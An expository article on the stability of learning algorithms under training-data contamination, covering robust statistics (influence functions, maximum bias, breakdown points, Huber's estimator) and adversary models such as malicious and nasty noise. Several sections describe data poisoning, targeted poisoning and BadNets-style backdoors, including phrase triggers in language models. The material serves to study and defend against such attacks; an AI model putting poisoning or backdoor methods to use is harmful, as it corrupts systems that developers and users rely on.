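# Stability of Learning Algorithms under Small Contamination of the Training Data

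## What it means for a learner to be stable when some of its data are corrupted

A learning algorithm is stable under contamination if corrupting a small share of its training data can make only a small difference to what it learns. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of statistical methods that keep working when their assumptions are slightly wrong. Ronchetti, in *Robust inference*, traces the field to three works by John Tukey (1960), Peter Huber (1964) and Frank Hampel (1968). Tukey found that some standard procedures are strongly affected by deviations almost too small to notice. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits him with showing, if only implicitly, that robustness is a problem of stability. The same theory now provides the formal account of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change the trained model.

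Stability can mean that corrupting some of the training data has little effect on the model's parameters, on its average error, or on its answer for one particular input. A learner can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another.

### The learner as a map

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, treat a learning algorithm as a function A that takes a dataset S of n examples and returns a model A(S). Each example z is usually a pair, an input x (such as an email) and a label y (such as spam or not spam), and the model is a function that labels new inputs. The examples given to A are the training data. The developer checks the model on separate examples, called test data. Bousquet and Elisseeff also assume that A involves no randomness and does not depend on the order of the examples. Neural network training usually breaks both assumptions, so A(S) is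 better thought of as a random model when A trains a neural network.

A loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly a model f does on an example z. It might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the squared gap between a predicted number and the true one. The average loss over the clean distribution (the distribution that produces the uncorrupted data, and on which the model has to do well) is the model's risk, R(f). Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because nobody knows the distribution. The standard substitute is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the smallest average loss on the training data:

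A(S) = the f that minimises (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f, zᵢ)

Practitioners often add a penalty for large parameters. For instance, the lecture notes *Algorithmic Stability* define a learner that minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖f‖², where a larger λ reduces how much any single example can change the model.

Each example has weight 1/n in that sum, but one bad example in a hundred can change the result by far more than one per cent. Suppose 100 adult heights average 170 cm, and a clerk types 10,000 in place of a height of 170. The total grows by 9,830, so the mean rises by 98.3 cm, to 268.3 cm. The median (the midpoint between the 50th and 51st heights in sorted order) hardly moves, because the false entry can shift it by at most one place up the list. If the heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, one place near the middle of the list is a difference of about 2 mm.

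Both numbers come from empirical risk minimisation. The mean is the value of θ that minimises the average squared loss (x − θ)², and the median is the value that minimises the average absolute loss |x − θ|. With squared loss, a point's influence on the estimate is proportional to its distance from it, so one sufficiently distant point outweighs the other 99. Absolute loss gives every point equal influence wherever it lies, so the entry of 10,000 has the same effect as one more tall person. The choice of loss can therefore decide whether the learner is stable, even without any added defences.

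Anyone who looked at the list would spot a person 100 metres tall. But ten entries of 195 cm in place of ten true heights of 170 cm would pass most checks and still raise the mean by 2.5 cm. Tukey worried more about such barely detectable contamination than about gross errors, which he expected people to catch. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, gives further reasons not to rely on cleaning the data before averaging. Outliers are hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to compare them with, and several outliers can mask one another.

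### Where the corruption comes from

Much contamination is accidental. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* mentions biological datasets, in which natural outliers are common. It also distinguishes two kinds of accident that need different remedies: small errors in every measurement, and errors of any size in a few measurements. The first kind does little harm to the mean. If a clerk misreads each of 100 heights by up to 1 cm, the mean is off by at most 1 cm. Robust statistics is mainly about the second kind.

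Correctly recorded data can act as contamination when the assumed model is slightly wrong. For example, a statistician may assume that heights in a group follow a bell curve when the group includes a few children. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) show in *Robust Statistics* that a learner that withstands an adversary who rewrites a small share of the sample also copes with a slightly wrong model of this kind. Statisticians originally developed the theory to handle such models.

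Attackers can also corrupt training data deliberately. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that ordinary computer security keeps outsiders away, while the builders of large training sets let them contribute by collecting text and images from anonymous sources on the web. An attacker need only put corrupted material online and wait for someone to collect it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for large models.

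Mathematicians mostly assume the worst possible corruption, whatever its cause. This may be too pessimistic for typing errors, but a guarantee that holds against the worst corruption of a given size also holds against all the milder ones.

### What an attacker may want

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning. In an early case from 2008, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and a spam filter trained on these messages began to flag legitimate email as spam.

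Targeted poisoning aims only to make the model fail on one particular test input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data to get their own loan approved. The paper measures how hard such an attack is by the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change to get the desired prediction. For one image of a handwritten digit, the attacker had to change only two of the thousands of training labels to have it classified as a 4.

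A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first one in 2017, in an attack called BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Backdoors in language models work the same way, with a phrase as the trigger. To use a backdoor, the attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at test time.

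NIST observes that developers tend to notice general degradation because they monitor accuracy anyway. But targeted poisoning and backdoors can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

In evasion, by contrast, the attacker alters only the input at test time. NIST cites a New Jersey man who, according to US prosecutors, wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service. He had no influence on the system's training. In the notation above, evasion concerns how much f(x) changes when x changes a little and the model f is fixed, while poisoning concerns how much A(S) changes when S changes a little and x is fixed. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which covers both in one chapter, describes the step from evasion to poisoning as a change in where the attack occurs.

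### The general form

Let ε, the contamination fraction, be the share of the training data that is corrupt. The instability of a learner A at a dataset S is then

Δ(ε) = the largest d(A(S), A(S′)) over all S′ that differ from S in at most a fraction ε of the examples,

where d is some measure of the distance between two models. Loh writes this down for estimates of a single number, with d as the absolute difference. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* leaves d open. For the heights and ε = 0.1, the mean has an infinite Δ, since the ten false entries can be as large as the attacker likes. The median has a Δ of about 1.8 cm: at worst the false entries push it ten places along the list.

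The definition must specify how S′ may differ from S. The attacker might add, remove or replace examples, or might have access only to the labels. The type of change matters a good deal. If all the heights lie between 150 and 190 cm, removing one moves the mean by about 0.2 cm at most, whereas replacing one can move it any distance. Removal can do serious harm only if the data already contain an extreme value. The exact models of contamination also specify whether the attacker sees the sample before choosing what to corrupt.

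The distance d specifies what is supposed to be stable. For the heights this hardly needs specifying, because the model is a single number. For a classifier there are at least three candidates. One is the distance between the two sets of parameters. Another is the difference in average loss on clean data, |R(A(S′)) − R(A(S))|. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures damage this way, as the clean-data risk after poisoned training minus the clean-data risk after clean training. Or d can record whether the prediction on one given input x has changed, which is the distance relevant to the loan applicant.

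Measures of stability based on parameters, predictions and average loss can disagree badly. A linear classifier multiplies the input features by weights, adds up the results and predicts a label from the sign of the total. Doubling every weight changes the parameters a lot but leaves every prediction the same, while a tiny change in the weights can flip the label of an input close to the boundary. Such a flip may barely affect average loss. If there are 10,000 equally likely inputs and the attacker changes the answer on one of them, the error rate changes by only 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor may not cause even that much change, since clean data practically never contain the trigger. A learner whose average loss is provably stable may therefore still be highly vulnerable to targeted poisoning and backdoors.

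Bousquet and Elisseeff made a similar distinction in 2002, although they were studying the gap between training error and true error and considered only changes to a single example. They say an algorithm has error stability β if removing any one training example changes the risk by at most β. It has uniform stability β if the removal changes the loss on every possible example z by at most β. Uniform stability implies error stability, because an average of changes cannot exceed the largest of them. Error stability does not imply uniform stability, because changes in loss can cancel. If the loss falls on half the inputs and rises by the same amount on the other half, the risk stays the same.

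Finally, a bound on Δ might hold for every dataset S or only for typical ones. The median looks very stable on ordinary heights, but no finite bound on its change holds for every S. If 50 people measure exactly 150 cm and the other 50 exactly 190 cm, the median is 170 cm. Changing one 150 to 10,000 moves it to 190 cm, and it would move further if the gap between the two groups were wider.

The same is true of any estimate that goes up by c when every data point goes up by c. Raising the n points of a dataset by c, one at a time, moves the estimate by c in total, so at least one of the n steps must move it by at least c/n. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite bound on the effect of changing one point holds for every dataset of size n. Useful guarantees for such estimates therefore apply to samples that a reasonable clean distribution would produce. Tukey's later work concentrated on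 the actual sample and used "resistance" for insensitivity to small changes in it, as distinct from "robustness" to small changes in the underlying population. According to Huber, a theorem of Hampel's shows that the two are equivalent for most practical purposes.

### Stability is not accuracy

A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same model has Δ = 0 for every S and every ε, but it is useless. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, calls such an estimate "stupid" and notes that it never breaks down under the usual definition, in which an estimate breaks down if contamination can drive it beyond all limits. An estimator that always answers "170 cm" happens to be right about the group above, but it would be 10 cm out for a group that averages 160 cm. Statisticians exclude such estimators by adding a condition, usually the one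 from the last argument, that the estimate must shift when all the data shift.

If d is a true distance, the triangle inequality shows how the two requirements combine. Write f* for the model that the learner ought to find. Then

d(A(S′), f*) ≤ d(A(S′), A(S)) + d(A(S), f*).

A learner's error after corruption is at most its instability plus its error on clean data. The constant learner has zero instability, but its error on clean data has no guaranteed limit. The mean is at least as accurate as any standard estimate on large, clean samples from a normal distribution, but an attacker can make its instability arbitrarily large with a single false entry.

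Robust learning needs both terms to be small, but reducing one can increase the other. For example, if the heights are clean data from a bell curve, Loh's formulas for large samples give the median a variance π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean. The median therefore needs about 157 people to match the precision that the mean achieves with 100.

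## What counts as a small contamination

"One per cent of the data is bad" can mean that each record had a one per cent chance of being bad, or that someone read the whole dataset and rewrote the one per cent of records where changes would do the most damage. A learner may withstand the first kind of contamination but not the second, so every stability guarantee has to specify which kind it covers. Below, P is the clean distribution and n is the number of training examples.

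### From a mixture to a full rewrite

Huber's 1964 model is the mildest of the standard contamination models. Each training example is drawn independently from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, which means it comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. Q can be any distribution. Whoever chooses it may know P and the learning algorithm, but must choose before any data are drawn. Huber contamination only adds bad points, so it cannot make any kind of clean example rarer than 1 − ε times its usual frequency.

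Data can also go missing. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* defines subtractive contamination as draws from P conditional on an event of probability 1 − ε. For example, a survey of heights might never reach the tallest 10 per cent of people. If heights follow a bell curve with mean 170 cm and standard deviation 7 cm, the survey's average will be about 1.4 cm too low. Leaving out a different tenth of the population could not lower it further.

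A more general model lets the adversary remove a share ε of P and put the same amount of probability elsewhere. The adversary can then produce exactly the distributions within total variation distance ε of P. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) These include all of Huber's mixtures, because the mixture changes the probability of an event A by ε|Q(A) − P(A)|, which is at most ε. They also include many distributions that are not Huber mixtures. For example, shifting a bell curve's centre from 170 cm to 171.7 cm gives a distribution at a distance of just under 0.1 from the original, but no Huber mixture produces it for any ε below 1. A Huber mixture keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the original probability at every height, while the shifted curve drops below any fixed fraction of the original far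 enough down the left tail.

In the oblivious model of Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, the adversary chooses εn positions in the dataset, and the values it will write there, before the n clean examples are drawn. The false values may depend on one another, which Huber's model rules out. For instance, the adversary could choose ten false heights that average exactly 170 cm, inflating the spread of the data while barely changing the mean. But because it picks positions blindly, it overwrites a random selection of clean points, so in effect it only adds false ones. The model is therefore neither stronger nor weaker than the total variation model, where the adversary can remove clean points selectively but the data remain independent draws. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, use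 the term differently, calling any adversary oblivious if it has to choose a distribution before the draw, which includes the total variation model.

Strong contamination removes all of these limits. The adversary sees the complete clean sample, knows the algorithm, and replaces up to εn examples of its choice with arbitrary ones. In the earlier example, ten false entries of 195 cm replaced typical heights and raised the mean by 2.5 cm. An adversary who can see the list would replace the ten shortest people instead, raising the mean by about 3.7 cm. Hopkins and colleagues also call this model "Huber contamination", which usually refers to the mixture.

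### Why strong contamination covers a wrong model

An algorithm that withstands strong contamination also works when the model is slightly wrong, and the proof uses couplings. A coupling of two distributions P and P′ is a way of drawing a pair (X, Y) so that X alone follows P and Y alone follows P′. The total variation distance between P and P′ is the smallest probability of X ≠ Y over all couplings.

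A toss X of a fair coin and a toss Y of a coin that shows heads with probability 1/2 + ε can be coupled so that they disagree with probability ε. If X is heads, Y is heads too; if X is tails, Y is heads with probability 2ε. No coupling can do better, because the two probabilities of heads differ by ε, and that difference can only come from tosses on which the coins disagree. For general distributions, the region under both density curves has area 1 minus the total variation distance. With that probability, X and Y share a single value drawn from this region; otherwise, each is drawn from what remains under its own curve.

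Now suppose that a statistician designs an algorithm for P, but the data really come from P′, which is within ε of P.

1. Draw n independent pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) from the best coupling. The X's are a clean sample from P, and the Y's are the data that the algorithm receives.
2. An adversary who sees the X's can produce the Y's. For each Xᵢ it draws a Yᵢ from the coupling, given that value of Xᵢ, and overwrites Xᵢ wherever the two differ.
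3. Each pair differs with probability at most ε, independently of the others. The number K of overwritten points is therefore binomial, with a mean of at most εn, and a standard inequality (Chernoff's) gives a probability of at most e^(−εn/3) that K reaches 2εn.
4. Outside that rare event, the data are a sample from P that a strong adversary with contamination fraction 2ε could have produced, and the algorithm withstands such adversaries by assumption.

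With 10,000 examples and ε = 1%, K averages at most 100, and the chance that it reaches 200 is below one in 10¹⁴. Doubling ε is more than enough here, since 1.3% already covers three standard deviations. With only 100 examples, K can exceed 2 about 8 per cent of the time, so the randomness of the count matters in small samples.

### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists developed their own models of contamination for classification, where some unknown function gives every input its correct label. Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li analysed it in 1993, including how the noise rate limits accuracy. For each example in turn, independently with probability ε, an adversary replaces both the input and the label with whatever it likes, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. In the nasty noise of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), the adversary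 sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, and only their number is random.

Nasty noise is strong contamination with a binomial instead of a fixed budget. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the adversary may let the number of corruptions depend on the sample, as long as that number is binomially distributed overall. It could therefore corrupt more points in the samples where this does the most harm.

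Under malicious noise, coin flips determine which examples the adversary can replace, so clean examples disappear only at random. Choosing which ones disappear helps the adversary little if the learner has unlimited computing time. A learner that searches through every function in its class for the one that agrees with the most examples has an error proportional to ε under either kind of noise.

For algorithms that run in polynomial time, the answer depends on whether they must work for every distribution of inputs. If they must, Blanc and colleagues prove that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at rate ε is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, although the guaranteed error rises from e to roughly e(1 − ε) + ε. This holds mainly because removing clean examples only changes the distribution of inputs, and such a learner already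 works for any distribution.

If the learner only has to work for one known distribution of inputs, that argument fails and the gap can be arbitrarily large. Assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which most of cryptography requires. Then for every number r there is a class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate ε, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate ε/r. The labels of some inputs encode many copies of a secret key, and the remaining labels look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can add wrong copies alongside the right ones, but a learner that sees the same input with both labels knows not to trust that part of the key. A nasty adversary overwrites the right copies, so the learner sees no conflicting labels. The class is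 artificial, so the result shows that the gap is possible, not that it will occur in practice.

Many algorithms ignore contradictions, so if the same input appears once with each label, the pair has no effect on the output. With such an algorithm, a malicious adversary can imitate removing an example by adding a copy with the opposite label. Replacing an example then takes two corruptions, one to cancel it and one to insert a false example. Accordingly, Blanc and colleagues show that if an efficient learner of this type tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, it can be turned into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below ε/2.

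A weaker adversary can change only the labels, as a careless or bribed annotator might. If the adversary chooses which labels to change after seeing the sample, this is called nasty classification noise. In the oblivious version, called agnostic noise, the adversary chooses before seeing the sample, and the labels come from a function that disagrees with the correct one on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

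Another adversary can add examples only if their labels are correct. This models an attacker who puts images on the web for honest annotators to label. Such an attacker might also add many legitimate emails about lotteries to a spam filter's training set. The correct function still fits all of the data perfectly, so it still minimises the empirical risk. But other functions may fit perfectly too, and the added examples can influence which one the learner picks.

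### Does it help to see the sample first?

Seeing the sample helps an adversary greatly against some algorithms. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give the example of an algorithm that counts the heads in fair coin tosses and accepts if the count is a multiple of 100. With a million tosses, an adaptive adversary, who sees the tosses, never has to change more than 50 of them, or 0.005 per cent, to make the algorithm accept. An oblivious adversary, who does not see them, can bias the coin a little, but the count still varies by hundreds from sample to sample, so the chance of acceptance stays near 1 per cent.

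That algorithm is contrived, but a more natural one has the same weakness. Blanc and colleagues cite a 2021 result of Deng and colleagues on the lasso, a standard method for selecting the relevant variables in a regression. In some settings, a lasso-based procedure finds the right variables when an oblivious adversary adds points but often fails when an adaptive one does.

A simple remedy is to collect m examples, many more than the n the algorithm needs, and run the algorithm on n of them chosen at random. The adversary can still corrupt a share ε of the m, but it does not know which ones the algorithm will use, so in the coin example it can no longer control the count. Blanc and colleagues proved that this works for every algorithm when the adversary only adds points. They also found that an algorithm needs no remedy if it uses the data only through estimated averages of bounded quantities.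 Changing a share ε of the examples moves such an average by at most about ε, whether or not the adversary has seen them. As far as they knew, every algorithm with a proof of robustness to adversarial noise could be written to use only such averages.

Blanc and Valiant extended the result to all the types of corruption above. Their theorem compares an algorithm that faces an oblivious adversary with the subsampled version of it that faces the adaptive adversary of the same type and budget. Take any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether its error exceeds 1 per cent. The highest probability of a "yes" that the adversary can bring about differs between the two cases by at most τ, provided that m is of the order of

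n⁴ (ln D)² / τ⁴,

where D is the number of values, including the original, that a single example can end up with. If the adversary can only delete examples, or only flip labels that take two values, then D = 2. If it can write in anything, D is the number of possible examples, and ln D is proportional to the number of bits it takes to store one.

Blanc and Valiant show that, for each adaptive adversary, some random choice among oblivious adversaries has nearly the same effect after subsampling. At least one of those oblivious adversaries must do as much damage as they do on average, so the adaptive adversary has at most a slight advantage over the worst oblivious one. The random choice is needed because a single contaminated distribution cannot always reproduce the effect of an adaptive adversary. Suppose that the data are fair coin tosses, ε is 1/2, and the adversary turns every toss into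 whichever side came up more often. The algorithm sees all heads half the time and all tails the other half. Independent draws from a single distribution cannot produce this, but a random choice between an oblivious adversary that always writes heads and one that always writes tails can.

"Equivalent" in their title therefore allows for a different algorithm and a much larger sample. For n = 1,000, the factor n⁴ alone is 10¹². This is an upper bound and may be much larger than necessary, but some increase is unavoidable. Suppose the data are uniform over an unknown subset of N possible values, the adversary can remove half the data, and the task is to estimate the size of the subset to within a constant factor. About √N examples are enough if the adversary is oblivious, but about N are necessary if it is adaptive. With only about √N examples, the main evidence of the subset's size is how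 often values repeat, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

Canonne and colleagues found a gap between adaptive and oblivious adversaries in a more standard problem, deciding whether the mean of a high-dimensional bell curve is zero or at least some given distance from zero. When the dimension is very large compared with the other quantities, an adaptive adversary raises the number of examples required by a factor of about 1/ε over an oblivious one, or about 100 at ε = 1%, ignoring logarithms and constants. The gap remains when the adaptive adversary can only add points, so it does not come from removing clean ones. It seems to vanish for fast algorithms, which appear to need the larger number against either adversary. It is also absent when estimating the mean rather than testing it.

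Blanc and Valiant's theorem also needs D to be finite. Continuous data have to be rounded first, which is harmless for any algorithm that reads a limited number of digits. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that an adaptive adversary can be more powerful than an oblivious one when the set of values is infinite. They construct a class of distributions that is learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points. When an adaptive adversary adds them, no sample size is enough to learn the class, even up to an error proportional to ε. Their adversary uses the fact that if deleting certain points from a sample of one distribution makes it look like a sample of another, then adding such points to a sample of the second makes it look like the first. Lechner and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived.

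These results bear on whether keeping training data secret helps a developer. Canonne and colleagues suggest secrecy as a possible partial defence against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that it adds little robustness. Both can be right, because secrecy may matter to a developer who cannot get more data, and much less to one who can collect a far larger set and subsample from it.

### A fraction or a count

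In Huber's model, ε is the probability that any given point is bad, so the share of bad points in a dataset varies around ε. With 100 examples and ε = 1%, the dataset has no bad points about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. A strong adversary with the same ε corrupts exactly one point. With a million examples the distinction hardly matters, because the number of bad points is then 10,000, give or take a few hundred.

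When an adversary adds points, the contamination fraction also depends on the denominator. Lechner and colleagues divide the number of added points by the size of the clean sample, so ten bad points added to 100 good ones count as 10 per cent. The more common convention defines ε as the bad points' share of the final dataset, so the same ten points count as 9.1 per cent. To reach a share ε of the final dataset, the adversary has to add ε/(1 − ε) bad points for every clean one.

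The adversary's budget can also be a fixed number of examples, k, regardless of the dataset's size, n. For any single dataset this is the same as a fraction k/n, but that fraction shrinks as the dataset grows. Someone who controls ten web pages controls 10 per cent of a dataset of 100 pages but only 0.001 per cent of a dataset of a million, whereas a contractor who supplies 1 per cent of all the data can corrupt more examples as the dataset grows. Collecting more clean data protects against the owner of the ten pages if attacks need a certain fraction of the data, but not if they need only a certain number of examples. For language models, only experiments can settle which is the case.

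## Influence, maximum bias and breakdown: three measures of stability

*A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defines stability as a yes-or-no property. An estimator is qualitatively robust if a small enough change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. Three other measures quantify stability. The influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small contamination, the maximum bias is the largest shift in the estimate that contamination of a given fraction ε can cause, and the breakdown point is the smallest ε at which contamination can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

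### Stability as continuity

Hampel measured the change in the data with the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within δ of each other if some coupling of X, drawn from one, and Y, drawn from the other, makes them differ by more than δ with probability at most δ. Total variation distance counts even the slightest difference between X and Y, while the Prokhorov distance gives little weight to small ones. If a clerk rounds exact heights in metres to the nearest centimetre, the total variation distance between the exact and rounded heights is 1, the largest possible, but the Prokhorov distance is at most 0.005. His definition therefore covers both small errors in every measurement and errors of any size in a few.

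Qualitative robustness at P means that for every ρ > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever Q is within δ of P, the estimate's distribution under Q is within ρ of its distribution under P. The same δ must work for every sample size n.

Most estimators depend only on the proportions in which values occur in the data, so each is a function T that assigns an estimate T(P) to each distribution P. Hampel proved that the estimator is robust if T is continuous. The mean is not continuous anywhere, because moving a share δ of the population to a height K shifts the mean by roughly δK, and K can be arbitrarily large. The median is continuous wherever the population has a single median, but not in the earlier example of a group split evenly between 150 cm and 190 cm.

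Continuity does not limit how fast the estimate moves as the fraction ε of bad data grows. An estimate that shifts by 1,000ε cm and one that shifts by ε cm are both continuous, but 1 per cent of bad data moves the first by 10 cm and the second by 0.01 cm.

### The influence function

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, supplied the missing rate, which is essentially the first derivative of the estimator. Mix the clean distribution with a small amount of data that all sit at one point x, and divide the resulting shift by the amount:

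IF(x) = the limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)P + εΔₓ) − T(P)] / ε,

where Δₓ is the distribution that always produces x. This is Huber contamination with all the bad data in one place.

For the mean, the contaminated value is (1 − ε)μ + εx, so the shift is ε(x − μ) and the influence is x − μ, which has no upper limit. For the median of a standard normal distribution, if the bad data is at any x above zero, the new median m satisfies (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below m. For small ε this gives Φ(m) ≈ 1/2 + ε/2. Near zero, Φ rises at a rate of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so m ≈ (ε/2)/0.399 = 1.253ε. The influence is +1.253 for every x above zero and −1.253 for every x below it.

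For the heights, 1.253 standard deviations is 8.8 cm. Replacing a short person in the list of 100 with a very tall false entry removes an influence of −8.8 cm and adds one of +8.8 cm, each with weight 1/100. The resulting shift is 2 mm, the same as that found by counting places in the sorted list.

The influence function also determines an estimator's precision on clean data. In large samples, an estimate's error is approximately the average of the influences of the n data points, so its variance is approximately the mean of IF² divided by n. For the mean of a standard normal, this gives 1/n. For the median, IF² equals 1.253² = π/2 at every point, so the variance is about 1.57/n, which explains the 57 extra people in the earlier comparison.

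The median is sensitive to small changes at the centre of the data. Its influence jumps there from −1.253 to +1.253, so moving a person from just below the median to just above it has as much effect as moving the shortest person to the top of the list. With the mean, a tiny change in one height has a tiny effect. An estimator can therefore resist gross errors well and still be sensitive to rounding at one particular point.

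### Maximum bias

An attacker has a definite budget, not an infinitesimal one. The maximum bias under Huber contamination is

b(ε) = the largest |T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P)| over all distributions Q.

It is infinite for the mean at every ε above zero. For the median, the worst Q puts all its data on one side, and how far out they lie makes no difference. The equation for m above then holds exactly, so

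b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

This is 0.013 standard deviations at ε = 0.01 and 0.14 at ε = 0.1. No other estimate that shifts along with the data does better. For the heights, 0.14 standard deviations is about 1 cm. A strong adversary corrupting the same fraction of the data can reach the earlier figure of 1.8 cm because it can also delete people below the median.

Loh shows that, for small ε, the maximum bias is approximately ε times the largest influence. As a rule of thumb, Hampel and his co-authors suggested that this linear approximation tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The median breaks down at 1/2. At a quarter of that, ε = 0.125, the approximation gives 0.157 and the true value is 0.180, so it is 13 per cent too low. At ε = 0.25, it gives 0.313 and the true value is 0.431, so it is 27 per cent too low. Anyone who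 wants a guarantee should use the exact formula, because the approximation understates the bias.

More data will not reduce this bias. The median's random error on standard normal data is about 1.253/√n, which falls to 0.013 at roughly 10,000 observations. In larger samples, the bias from 1 per cent of contamination in the worst place exceeds the random error, and a statistician who reports only the standard error will be overconfident.

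### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad entry among n can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The median of 100 heights is the average of the 50th and 51st values in sorted order. With 49 false entries, both values stay within the range of the true heights, but with 50, an attacker can make the 51st arbitrarily large, so the median's breakdown point is 50 per cent. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest 10 per cent of values before averaging has a breakdown point of 10 per cent, between those of the mean and the median.

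If adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to an estimate, the estimate's breakdown point is at most one half. Suppose an attacker adds c to half of the heights. The same list would result if every height had originally been c greater and the attacker had subtracted c from the other half. If corrupting half the data could move the estimate by at most B, the estimate for this list would have to be within B of both the original estimate and the original estimate plus c, which is impossible when c is greater than 2B.

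Loh calls breakdown a very rough notion. The median, for example, has not broken down at ε = 0.49, but it can be off by 2.06 standard deviations, which leaves 98 per cent of the clean population on one side of it. The definition also fits poorly when the quantity of interest is bounded. A classifier's error rate cannot exceed 1, so contamination cannot move it without limit, but a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions with a 50 per cent error rate is already useless.

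### Huber's compromise

The median pays for its stability with precision. The estimator in Huber's 1964 paper gives up a little stability to get most of the precision back. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards that paper as the founding work of the "stability theory of statistical procedures". Huber's loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

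ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k.

The estimate is the θ that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − θ). At the minimum, the errors xᵢ − θ, each clipped to [−k, k], add up to zero. A very large k gives the mean, and a very small k gives the median. When the clean data are standard normal, the influence of a point x is x clipped to [−k, k], divided by the probability that a clean observation lies in that interval.

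With k = 1.345 standard deviations, a common choice, the results for a standard normal distribution are as follows.

| | Mean | Huber, k = 1.345 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest influence | no limit | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| Maximum bias at ε = 0.01 | no limit | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Maximum bias at ε = 0.1 | no limit | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Breakdown point | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Variance on clean data (mean = 1) | 1 | 1.05 | 1.57 |

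Huber's estimator therefore needs data from about 105 people to match the mean's precision with 100. In the list of heights, it treats the entry of 10,000 cm as if it were 9.4 cm above the estimate, so the estimate rises by only about 1 mm.

Two arguments lead to this estimator. Huber looked for the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance when the contamination is symmetric around the true centre, so that it adds noise but no bias. The best k then depends on ε, and is about 1.95 for 1 per cent contamination and 1.14 for 10 per cent. Hampel instead minimised the variance on clean data subject to a cap on the influence, and for a normal distribution he got the same family of estimators. An attacker is unlikely to contaminate the data symmetrically, so Hampel's argument is more relevant to data poisoning.

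The table assumes the standard deviation is known. If the statistician computes it in the usual way from the contaminated list, the false entry inflates it from 7 cm to about 980 cm. The cut-off then rises to about 13 metres, and the estimate moves by 13 cm instead of 1 mm. So the measure of spread has to be robust too.

### From one number to a trained model

The same derivative exists for a model with many parameters. Let θ̂ minimise the risk R(θ) on the clean distribution, and suppose that a share ε of the data now sits at one example z. The new parameters θ(ε) minimise (1 − ε)R(θ) + εℓ(θ, z), so the gradient is zero there:

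(1 − ε)∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0.

Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The result is H·θ′(0) − ∇R(θ̂) + ∇ℓ(θ̂, z) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂. Because ∇R(θ̂) is zero,

IF(z) = θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂, z).

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how sensitive the example's loss is to the parameters, and H measures the curvature of the risk on the rest of the data, which limits how far the parameters move. In a direction where the risk is nearly flat, H is close to zero and even a small gradient moves the parameters a long way. For the mean, with loss (x − θ)²/2, the gradient is −(x − θ) and H is 1, so the influence is again x − θ.

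By the chain rule, the model's output g(θ) for a test input changes at the rate −∇g(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂, z). For small ε, a prediction can therefore change in proportion to ε, while clean risk changes only in proportion to ε² because its gradient at θ̂ is zero.

Least-squares regression predicts a number y from features x as xᵀθ, with loss (y − xᵀθ)²/2. The formula gives

IF(x, y) = H⁻¹x(y − xᵀθ̂), with H = the average of xxᵀ.

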